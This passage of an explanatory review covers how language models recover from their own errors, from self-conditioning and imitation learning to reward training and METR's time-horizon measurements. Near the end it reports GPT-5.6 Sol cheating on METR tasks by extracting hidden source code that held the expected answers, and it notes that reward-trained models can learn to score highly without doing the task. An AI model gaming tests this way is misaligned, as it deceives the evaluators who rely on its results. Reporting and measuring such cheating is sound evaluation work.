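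People also have trouble proofreading their own text, and Tsui compares the models' failure to the human tendency to notice bias in others more readily than in oneself. The resemblance may be superficial, because a person who reads back "1 + 1 = 3" will usually notice the error, whoever wrote it. A model's failure to correct it therefore doesn't seem to be an inherited human weakness.

### A mathematical explanation

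Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, look for the cause in how disturbances spread through a network. At each step, a matrix J describes how a small change in the network's internal numbers affects the numbers at the next step. Multiplying these matrices gives the effect over a whole text of T steps:

F = J₁J₂…J_T

The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. Applying F repeatedly makes a disturbance die out when ρ is below 1, and makes some disturbances grow when ρ is above 1. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the model's own errors then persist and distort its judgement.

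They present this as a formal version of Tsui's explanation. In their view, fine-tuning on error-free examples raises ρ to 1 or above, and trial-and-error training lowers it below 1. They report ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary models with blind spots above 60%, and 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models with blind spots below 10%.

Their proof depends on treating a user's error as fixed text and the model's own error as a disturbance inside the network. Tsui's experiments do not contain this difference, because a language model also reads its own earlier words as fixed text, and the error presented as the model's own was text that a researcher had inserted.

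The explanation of "Wait" has a more basic problem. Petrova and Vejsiu give each correction word a strength between 0 and 1 and say that it works if its strength is above

(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

For a model with ρ = 1.31, this threshold is −0.13, so any word should work. They acknowledge that the threshold is meaningless when ρ is 1 or more, but in their theory, only those models have a blind spot. To match Tsui's result they use ρ = 0.95, but a model with that value should have no blind spot for "Wait" to fix. In the proof, they also derive that the strength must be below the threshold, but then conclude that it must be above it.

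The reported results are also inconsistent. Petrova and Vejsiu give 64.5% as the average blind spot of their four language models before any correction, but the rates they list for those models average about 36%. The 64.5% is Tsui's average for fourteen models. Their figure for "Wait", 6.9%, equals 64.5% reduced by 89.3%, the reduction Tsui reported. Disturbances inside a network may still contribute to the blind spot, but this paper is weak evidence that they do.

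### Errors the models made themselves

Tsui accepts that planted errors may not match the ones a model makes itself, and the 2026 revision includes a small test of the difference. In it, three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), each received their own earlier wrong answers in the user's message, where models usually correct planted errors well.

The models corrected few of their own errors. On mathematics problems from the ProcessBench collection, they corrected between 6.1% and 9.9%. Leaving out the two hardest groups of competition problems raised the rates only to between 10.5% and 12.5%. On a second collection, two of the models corrected 5.3% and 10.8% of their factual errors, and one of them corrected 4.3% of its mathematical errors. Some of these rates are imprecise because they come from fewer than 100 errors, but the rates are far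 below those for planted errors. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 65.2% of the planted errors in school mathematics when they came from the user, but 9.9% of its own errors on ProcessBench.

The blind spot can't explain this result, because the errors were already in the user's message. Even if these models treated their own answers exactly as they treat a user's, they would probably miss about nine in ten of their natural errors. This is likely because models tend to make mistakes on problems they can't solve, while many planted errors are in problems they could have solved. The bookkeeper has the same difficulty when she rereads her insurance entry, since she still holds the mistaken belief behind it.

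Larger models and reasoning models may do much better, since these were small models facing problems they had already failed. Even so, a test that plants errors in problems an imitator can solve may greatly overestimate its recovery rate, r, for the errors it makes itself at work.

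## Why can one mistake make an imitator more likely to make another?

Language models learn from text by many authors, some more careful than others. A model predicts text better if it can infer from the earlier part what sort of author wrote it. When it continues its own text, its earlier mistakes may suggest a careless author, and imitating a careless author means making more mistakes. Experiments confirm that mistakes in a model's context can lead to further mistakes, an effect called self-conditioning, but they have not shown that inference about the author causes it.

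### Careful and careless bookkeepers

Suppose a model learns from the ledgers of 1,000 bookkeepers. Of these, 900 are careful and get 1% of entries wrong, and 100 are careless and get 20% wrong. When an unknown bookkeeper from this group starts a new ledger, the chance that the first entry is wrong is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 2.9%.

Suppose the first entry is wrong. If all 1,000 bookkeepers made one entry each, the careful ones would make 9 errors and the careless ones 20. The chance that this bookkeeper is careless is therefore 20/29, or about 69%, so the chance that the next entry is wrong rises to 0.69 × 0.20 + 0.31 × 0.01, or 14.1%.

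| Ledger so far | Chance that the author is careless | Predicted error rate for the next entry |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 10% | 2.9% |
| One error | 69% | 14.1% |
| Two errors | 98% | 19.6% |
| One error, then 10 correct entries | 21% | 5.0% |
| One error, then 20 correct entries | 3% | 1.6% |

These predictions are correct for a stranger's ledger, where an error on the first line is a reason to expect more. But if the model is writing the ledger itself and treats its own first entry like anyone else's, then after one mistake it makes another with probability 14.1%.

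If a bookkeeper gets 1% of entries wrong regardless of earlier mistakes, a model of that bookkeeper alone would still predict a 1% error rate after a mistake. Real people's mistakes do cluster, for example when they are tired, so a model of one real person might predict more errors after the first, since it could indicate a bad day. But one person's good and bad days usually differ less than the most and least careful people in a large crowd.

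In the mixed group, the inference alone makes errors cluster but doesn't raise their average rate. If the model's predictions are exactly right and it writes by sampling from them, about one ledger in ten will be careless and the rest careful, as in the human group, and the average error rate will stay at 2.9% at every step.

The average rises if the model also makes errors of its own, for instance because it is bad at arithmetic. Each error multiplies the odds that the author is careless by 20, and it takes about 14 correct entries to cancel that. If the model gets more than about one entry in 15 wrong even while imitating a careful author, nearly all its ledgers will eventually shift to the careless style. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* gives a formula in which earlier errors raise the error rate for the rest of the run. In the bookkeeping example, by contrast,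 the predicted rate never exceeds 20%, and a series of correct entries lowers it again.

This arithmetic does not cover errors that neither kind of bookkeeper makes, such as inventing a supplier.

### Treating one's own choice as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) describes a more general form of the problem. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from her choices and their results without seeing what she knew, so it learns that the opened box contains the prize, which is always true when the expert chooses. When the model chooses, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the real chance is one half.

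Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, a term from causal inference. The model chooses an action without access to the hidden fact, so the result is evidence about that fact but the choice is not. In the bookkeeping example, the hidden fact is what kind of author is writing. A model that treated its own entries as interventions would still predict an error rate of 2.9% after making a mistake.

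A simulation with five slot machines shows how the delusion can keep a model from learning from failure. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and picks it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. If the model treats its own pick as the expert's, picking a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best, relative to any other machine, by 6. If the machine then pays nothing, those odds fall only by a factor of 3, so a failed attempt doubles the odds in favour of the machine that just failed. In two of the three 20-attempt runs that Ortega and colleagues print, the model settled on a wrong machine. In all three runs where it treated its picks as interventions, it ended up mostly choosing the best one.

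More recordings or a larger model won't remove this bias, because the recordings still omit what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues propose questioning the expert during training, as DAgger does, provided that she knows the hidden fact. The problem also disappears if the model can observe it. For example, if a ledger's heading reliably identified a careful bookkeeper, one error would add little information about how careful she is.

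### Keeping a running total

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's earlier errors cause later ones. They gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The model didn't need to plan or use outside knowledge, because the researchers chose each word and the list stayed in its context. It had to answer without writing out any working.

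All but the two smallest of the seven models got nearly every first step right. But within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Mistakes also became more likely as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each addition separately, so a model that added correctly to a wrong total still got credit for that turn. The rise therefore reflects new mistakes, not just old ones carried forward.

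Later turns also have more text before them, which can reduce accuracy by itself. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which shows an effect of length. It fell further as the share of errors increased. Because the history was the same length, this further fall came from its content.

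Larger models lost less accuracy as tasks got longer, but they were not better at handling earlier errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell as the researchers added errors to that history.

Sinha and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Telling models to check and recalculate the previous total at each turn had mixed results. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the extra text used up their context sooner. Qwen3 models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.
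- Having Gemma3 models write out their working did not remove the effect.
- Showing a model only its most recent turns did help. This suits a running total, where only the last value matters, but a bookkeeper often needs entries from months ago.

Reasoning models, which the paper calls thinking models, did not show the effect. With thinking turned on, Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that trial-and-error training may have made these models aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation, or that the models may have worked out each turn afresh. In the reasoning that the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers, so they may have ignored the earlier errors without detecting or repairing them.

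The paper also ranks models by how many additions they could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 did 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 did 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 120. These rankings are out of date because developers have replaced these 2025 models. The experiments on earlier errors also tested particular models, and Sinha and colleagues note that further training could change the results.

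Evidence from more realistic tasks comes from a review of failed runs by AI agents that other researchers had annotated. An estimated 20% of failures on one benchmark, 33% on another and 48% on a third resembled self-conditioning, often because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. This evidence is weak, since an agent may repeat a mistake just because it can't do the task.

### Errors that length and clutter cause

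Some late errors appear even when a model's history contains no mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, process a simple ledger for 400 steps without written reasoning. At each step, the model had to count the records so far, copy a code, add two numbers and flag any code that had appeared before. Serval scored each part separately.

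In 20 runs, the model never lost count, and its copying and adding stayed roughly stable. Its chance of a first mistake in recognising duplicates rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. When Serval looked only at steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, the chance still rose, from about 0.1% to 1.2–1.3%. That analysis rests on five late errors on each of two computers, but it suggests that errors can become more frequent without self-conditioning. Later steps involve longer distances between duplicates and more codes to confuse.

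Irrelevant text can also disrupt a model that was doing well. When Serval inserted a block of unrelated text before every record, the model lost count in all 20 runs.

In another experiment, Serval changed one count in the model's history to ten more than the true value. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and had not corrected it 20 steps later. It kept adding one correctly, however, so it was carrying one error forward rather than making new ones. This result is compatible with the author-inference account, since a single error after about 100 good entries is little evidence about the author. When each later message began with the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in every run. Serval does not claim to have identified the mechanism.

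### Wrong turns in conversation

Early errors also persist in ordinary conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split the instructions for tasks such as writing a short program or solving a word problem into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across fifteen models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower than when the model received the full instructions at once. Putting all the pieces in a single message gave about 95% of the full-instruction score, so splitting the instructions lost little information.

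The models mostly became less consistent. Their scores in the best tenth of attempts fell by 16%, while the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. They often guessed at missing details, offered a full solution too early, and kept relying on it after the user supplied the real details. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, deteriorated about as much as the others.

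Laban and Hayashi also tried ending the conversation with a message that repeated all the instructions. GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, but it had scored 90.9% when the same pieces came in a single opening message. The 14-point gap must come from the conversation in between, which included the model's own premature answers and a lot of other text. The gap therefore doesn't measure the effect of the wrong answers alone.

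Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute that models become unreliable in conversation. They attribute the drop in performance to a misunderstanding between user and model about what the user wants, and report that their method greatly reduces it. The two explanations are partly compatible. A model may misunderstand the user and guess, then stick with the guess because it is in the context.

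### Is an inferred author the cause?

Errors in the context could lead to more errors through at least three mechanisms, each with different effects. If a model infers that the author is careless, it should make more mistakes of all kinds. If it treats an earlier answer as a sign of what the author knew, as in Ortega and colleagues' box example, it should repeat that answer with more confidence. If it simply copies patterns from the context, its new mistakes should resemble the earlier ones, regardless of who made those.

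Sinha and colleagues' experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. They suggest that models drift towards an error-prone personality, which is close to the author-inference account. But they measured how often models erred and did not test what the models had inferred.

Other experiments suggest that the cause is copying or misplaced confidence. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put randomly chosen wrong answers to multiple-choice questions into the models' context, and the models often repeated them. In a test on 50 difficult science questions, models also became more confident after seeing earlier answers, including incorrect ones. There is little reason to expect more confidence from a model that is imitating a careless author.

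Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave eleven reasoning models one or two wrong draft solutions to a problem and told them to check these before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. In a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24, Qwen3-32B solved 78% of problems with no draft, 43% with one wrong draft and 25% with two. The expressions that it and the other models wrote after seeing a wrong draft were closer in structure to that draft than the expressions they wrote from scratch. Accuracy still fell on most tasks even when the models were told the draft was wrong. Stronger commercial models lost less accuracy. GPT-5 lost at most about 6 points on any of four small sets of competition problems.

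These results limit the finding that thinking removes self-conditioning. A reasoning model could ignore its earlier answers in the running-total task, but reasoning did not fully protect Cheng and colleagues' models, which were told to examine the incorrect drafts. The drafts came from a set of strong models and appeared in the instructions, so the models examining them were not simply continuing their own careless text. It is therefore unlikely that the models erred only because they inferred that they were careless, although such an inference may contribute in other settings.

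A more direct test would keep the same errors in a ledger and change only what the model is told about who made them. One version would add a note saying that a careless bookkeeper wrote the earlier entries and a careful one has now taken over. The note should remove much of the effect if the model is inferring a careless author, and less of it if the model is copying patterns.

### Why hiding the mistake can make things worse

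If errors in the context cause more errors, deleting or correcting them there could prevent more. But in real work a mistake usually also has effects outside the model's own record, which Sinha and colleagues' task did not include. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested such edits with agents that fill in plans, such as a week of meals. They stopped 319 runs after the agent had entered a wrong value, edited the record of the run, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there.

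When Pakhomov and colleagues changed the record to show that the agent had entered the correct value, but left the wrong one in the plan, the models got 44% of the next few unfinished entries right, compared with 50% when the record was unedited. These entries included the wrong one if it was among the next few. With a truthful note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value, the models got 66% right, compared with 51% with a note of the same length that had no useful content. The two edits differ in several ways, including who appears to have written the correct value, so the experiment does not show exactly why one helped and the other hurt. The false record probably hurt because it hid work that still needed doing. If someone changed £450 to £540 in the imitator's log but not in the ledger, the log would look like the work of a careful bookkeeper, and the imitator would have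 no reason to correct the ledger.

A record that includes a repair may even help with later errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined pairs of errors in agents' runs to see whether recovering from one helped with the next. Agents recovered from 76.0% of the later errors when both errors were of the same type and 47.5% when they were of different types. The earlier repair may have shown the agent what to do, or made the record look like the work of someone who fixes mistakes. However, some types of error may be easier to recover from, and pairs of the same type may contain more of them.

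## Can recovery be taught by imitation, or does it take trial and error?

A language model can learn to correct mistakes by imitation alone if its training examples contain errors like its own, followed by corrections. Ordinary human text contains few such examples, so researchers have mostly used corrections written by a program or another AI model. Trial-and-error training, which rewards results, has worked better for teaching models to correct their own mistakes. It seems mainly to strengthen their existing habits of checking their work.

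### Learning from inserted mistakes

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a model can learn to correct itself just by predicting the next token. A program generated school-style word problems with step-by-step solutions, where each step calculates one quantity from earlier ones. On such problems, models most often go wrong by starting on a quantity before they have calculated everything it depends on. The program reproduced this mistake at the start of each step, with a set probability, by inserting a quantity that could not yet be calculated, then a marker for going back, then the correct step.

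Accuracy on test problems that needed 23 operations was 78% after error-free training and 94% after training with a 50% chance of a mistake at each step, though no training problem needed more than 15 operations. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so the models trained with mistakes had fewer problems to learn from.

This training could also have taught the models to make more mistakes, a risk that RaC avoided by leaving the robot's errors out of its data. Ye and colleagues tried not training the model to predict the inserted mistakes, but this made little difference. With mistakes inserted at a rate of 20%, models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem. The correct step was still the most likely one in the training data, so a model that favours likely steps seldom makes the mistake. A model that sampled steps in proportion to their probability would presumably make more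 mistakes.

Detecting errors turned out to be easier to learn than repairing them. In a model trained only on error-free solutions, a simple classifier could use the network's internal numbers to determine with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate. Just after the model made a mistake, the classifier could detect the problem about 60% of the time. But when Ye and colleagues used such a detector to send the model back to try again, accuracy on the hardest problems rose by only about two percentage points.

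Adding the corrections after pretraining also worked less well. Light fine-tuning, which adjusts a small number of parameters, brought no significant improvement and sometimes lowered accuracy. Retraining the whole network worked, but took about as much data as pretraining.

These results show that models can learn error recovery by plain imitation when the examples contain enough of it, which is the third condition for inheritance. They don't test the fourth, because the program inserted the kind of mistake that models tend to make. Human text would rarely provide such examples, since authors usually delete the errors they notice.

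### Copying another model's corrections

Distillation is a form of behaviour cloning in which developers train one model to reproduce text from another, usually stronger, model. When that text consists of reasoning traces full of checks and corrections, distillation tests whether imitation can teach error recovery.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, examined 14 models that developers had fine-tuned on reasoning traces. The original models almost never wrote "wait", but after fine-tuning, thirteen began using it. The exception, a model from Nvidia, opened its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. One of the thirteen, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, solved 89.5% of a set of competition-style mathematics problems, compared with 35.8% for the model it started from. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that small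 models did better after distillation than when trained directly by trial and error.

A model can score higher and use more correction words without repairing its errors. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) argues that training on examples rich in reflection improves a model's first answers without teaching it to correct them, and that the model then writes fluent reflective text that fixes nothing. Tsui tested correction more directly by planting errors, and in that test the distilled Llama model corrected far more of its own errors than an ordinary Llama of the same size.

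A model can therefore learn to recover from at least some kinds of error by imitating another model. Both are language models, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. A human demonstrator would show how to recover from fewer of the errors the imitator makes.

### When the mistakes are the model's own

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) compared imitation with trial and error as ways to teach a model to correct its own mistakes. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answered each mathematics problem, received a message that there might be an error, and answered again. It received the same message whether or not its first answer was right.

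They first trained the model to imitate corrections from its own earlier output. One training set contained only runs in which the model had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Another paired a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which a right answer stayed right. The table compares these approaches with SCoRe, their trial-and-error method.

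| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answers fixed (share of all problems) | Right answers spoiled (share of all problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful revisions, plus right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
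| Pairs, plus right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Kumar and colleagues found two reasons why the fixed examples fell short. First, models learned to give the best first answer they could and then change little or nothing. Second, training changed the model's mistakes, so it met situations that its examples did not cover, which is the gap that Ross and Bagnell analysed. As training on the pairs continued, the model got better at correcting first answers from its original version but worse at correcting the ones it now wrote itself.

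The contrast was even clearer in programming. After training on pairs, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8% of a set of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%. But when it revised its own programs, the share that worked fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. After SCoRe training, it did about as well on the other model's programs (60.6%), and revising its own raised the share that worked from 52.4% to 64.6%.

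SCoRe lets the model practise on its current mistakes, as DAgger does, but a checker's reward takes the place of the demonstrator's advice. Rewarding right answers was not enough by itself, because the model again learned to answer once and change nothing. SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first rewards the second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written. The second rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total, leaving out a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model, is

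r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

Without the bonus, correcting a wrong answer and changing a right answer to a wrong one both earn 1. If α is 2, for example, the correction earns 3 and the opposite change loses 1. First answers became more accurate, even though two right answers earn only 2, which might seem to encourage a wrong first answer.

In mathematics, SCoRe mostly taught the model when to leave an answer alone. The untrained model's accuracy fell 11.2 percentage points between its first and second answers, while the trained model's rose 4.4, an improvement of 15.6. Of that, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. The trained model fixed only 14.5% of its wrong answers. It did better on programs, fixing about a third of those that had failed.

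A model that revises its answer may be making a fresh attempt rather than repairing the first one. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compared models with people and found that asking a model to revise without new information works much like asking it to answer again. Fresh attempts of equal quality would spoil about as many right answers as they fixed wrong ones. The SCoRe-trained model fixed about four times as many as it spoiled, so it had learned something about which answers to change. However, it always received a prompt to check its answer, and it practised only one round of correction.

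More recent work suggests that imitation can also teach a model when to reconsider, if it uses the model's own mistakes. In *OPD-Aha* (2026), a student model answers questions about images, and training corrects it in states it reached itself. Early in training, the student became more likely to use words of reflection everywhere. Later this increase faded in most places but stayed strong just before the student stopped to reconsider.

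### Rewarding only the right answer

The third route uses no demonstrations of correction at all. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek describes it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from a base model, meaning one that has had only pretraining, and gave it questions with answers that a program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. Each answer earned a reward r for being correct and for following a simple format, and training made better-than-average answers more likely, using the score

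(r − average reward of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16)

If four of the 16 answers are right and all follow the format, each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The score applies to the whole answer, so a right answer gets the same credit whether the model made no mistakes or made one and fixed it. Checking isn't rewarded directly, but it becomes more common if answers that include it are right more often.

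The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students. Its answers grew much longer during training, and at one point it suddenly began to write "wait" more often. DeepSeek concluded that the model had learned to reflect and check its work without anyone teaching it to. The company also argued that training on human answers can hold a model back, because those answers often leave out these steps.

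Trial-and-error training needs a reliable way to check results. A program can verify that a ledger matches a bank statement, but the bookkeeper's mistaken insurance entry passes that test, so rewarding a model for passing would reinforce the mistake. DeepSeek acknowledges that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing. If another model judges the work, the trained model may learn to get high scores without doing the task well. For tasks without a reliable check, DeepSeek used human annotation to create examples and ran only a few hundred steps of trial-and-error training.

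### Did reward create self-correction?

Trial-and-error training can only reward what a model does. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, producing 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million answers in total. If one answer in 10,000 had contained a useful habit from the start, training could have rewarded it more than 500 times. A habit that appeared in one answer in a billion would probably never have come up, unless other changes in the model made it more likely. Researchers need to examine the model as it was before this training to find out whether reward created self-correction or strengthened it.

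Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model behind R1-Zero. A fair number of its answers already included reflection on its own work, such as "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly all the other base models they tested did this too, though different families tended to use different phrases.

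R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but reflection was not always associated with better answers. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected. For nearly half the questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without. This comparison may understate the benefit, since a model is probably more likely to reflect when an attempt is going badly.

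In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's earlier habits affect how much it improves with trial-and-error training. They gave the same training to two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Both models did poorly at first, but after training Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked its results and backed out of failed approaches far more often than Llama.

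Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on a small set of solutions that included backtracking, written by another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After the same trial-and-error training, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. It did just as well when all the example solutions reached wrong answers, so the gain must have come from the habits in them rather than the answers. Examples filled with placeholder text of the same length left Llama at about 30% to 35%, so length doesn't explain the gain.

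They also looked for these habits in human text. Checking and backtracking were rare in a sample of 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages. They selected pages that contained these habits from one of the collections and continued Llama's pretraining on them for 8.3 million tokens. Llama again caught up with Qwen, while a control version trained on pages with little of this behaviour did not. This is the best evidence here that human writing contains enough recovery to start the process, but the test is imperfect because an AI model rewrote the selected pages as questions, thoughts and answers before the training.

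*On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) offers some evidence that trial and error can teach recovery. After trial-and-error training without new demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced answers in which it corrected itself and backtracked. The paper presents three examples as strong evidence that reward brings out these behaviours. But the model had already been pretrained and fine-tuned as an assistant, so the examples don't show that the behaviours were new.

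Kou and colleagues tracked how often many openly available models wrote "wait" at different stages of training. In 18 cases, developers had applied trial-and-error training to a base model that hardly used the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of these cases the model still wrote "wait" less than once in 20,000 tokens. Some of the accuracy gains are overstated, because the prompt format gave certain base models very low scores. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers publish each stage of its training, the word was nearly absent after ordinary pretraining. It became about 100 times more common in the next stage, when the training data included reasoning traces.

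Training with rewards can also remove the word "Wait". Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 512 solutions containing sentences that began with "Wait", and it learned to write such sentences itself. After 400 steps of trial-and-error training, it had stopped using the word completely, while its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. They acknowledge that the word is not the same as the behaviour, since a model can check its work without announcing it. Their results therefore show where models got the vocabulary of self-correction, but don't establish how they learned to correct themselves.

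One of their experiments comes closer to measuring the skill. They gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some correct and some with an added arithmetic error, and recorded whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. Trial-and-error training raised how often it did so from 47.1% to 73.7% after an error, and from 19.9% to 25.4% after a correct partial solution. The model had inherited the word from its training data, but training with reward made it a better sign of an error. It was still unreliable. If 5% of partial solutions contained an error, only about 13% of the model's uses of "wait" would follow one after this training, compared with 11% before.

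### Three sources of recovery

These studies suggest that recovery has mixed origins. Training with reward strengthened checking and made it better targeted, but the models usually did some checking already. As the table shows, where that earlier checking came from matters to whether recovery is inherited from humans.

| Source of recovery | What the system learns from | Does it inherit recovery from people? |
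|---|---|---|
| Copied from people | Recordings of people finding and fixing errors, such as the bookkeeper's search for £90 | Yes |
| Copied from a machine | Reasoning traces by another model, or errors and corrections that a program inserted | Only as far as the machine learned it from people |
| Selected by reward | The system's own attempts, with credit for right results | No, although reward may build on habits that came from people |

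In the strict sense, an AI system inherits human error recovery only when it copies it from people, including from recoveries they demonstrate on purpose, as they did for RaC. Training with reward reinforces whatever leads to a right answer, whether or not a person would have done it. A bookkeeping system trained with reward might find missing money by trying thousands of combinations of entries, which no bookkeeper would do.

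Even base models no longer imitate only people. DeepSeek did not deliberately add machine-written text to DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining data, but it found that some of the web pages it had collected contained many answers by OpenAI's models. The reflection that Liu and colleagues saw in that base model could therefore come partly from text written by other models. Kou and colleagues tested four newer base models from the Qwen3.5 family, and all four regularly wrote "wait" before any further training.

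Developers then combine the three sources further. For the final version of R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples written in a natural, conversational style, and then used trial-and-error training. The resulting model wrote new answers, and DeepSeek selected the best for another round of fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, reports that this round used about 800,000 samples in all. A final stage of trial-and-error training followed. If a model trained this way corrects its own mistakes, that does not show that imitating people would have been enough.

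## Do AI agents fail faster than people as tasks get longer?

On the best-known set of long software tasks, AI agents' success rates fall more steeply than people's beyond the task length at which each group succeeds half the time. This is weak evidence about error recovery, because the same pattern could appear if neither people nor agents ever recovered from an error and the tasks differed in difficulty. Some analysts nevertheless took it as a sign that people are better at correcting their errors.

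### METR's time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests how long a task AI agents can complete. It gives them a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures the length of each task by the time a skilled person needs for it, however long the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. The prediction comes from fitting a curve to the agent's results:

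S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026). The last figure has a wide confidence interval, from 5 to 66 hours, because METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks that it completes to locate a horizon, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

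Later measurements are even less certain. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, but only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. METR (2026) reports that in one such run, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR considered none of its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol reliable.

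In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

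The kind of task also affects recovery. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's list of ways the tasks in its original study differ from real work. A program can score every task automatically, no task involves other agents, and very few are "punishing". When mistakes rarely do lasting damage, an agent has more chances to repair them. Horizons on messier work may be much shorter, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they are, based on data from inside OpenAI and Google.

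### A constant rate of failure

Success on long tasks could fall simply because they offer more chances to fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, so that its risk of failing in the next minute is the same however far it has got. Minutes here are minutes of human working time. The agent's success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, much as a radioactive substance decays:

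S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

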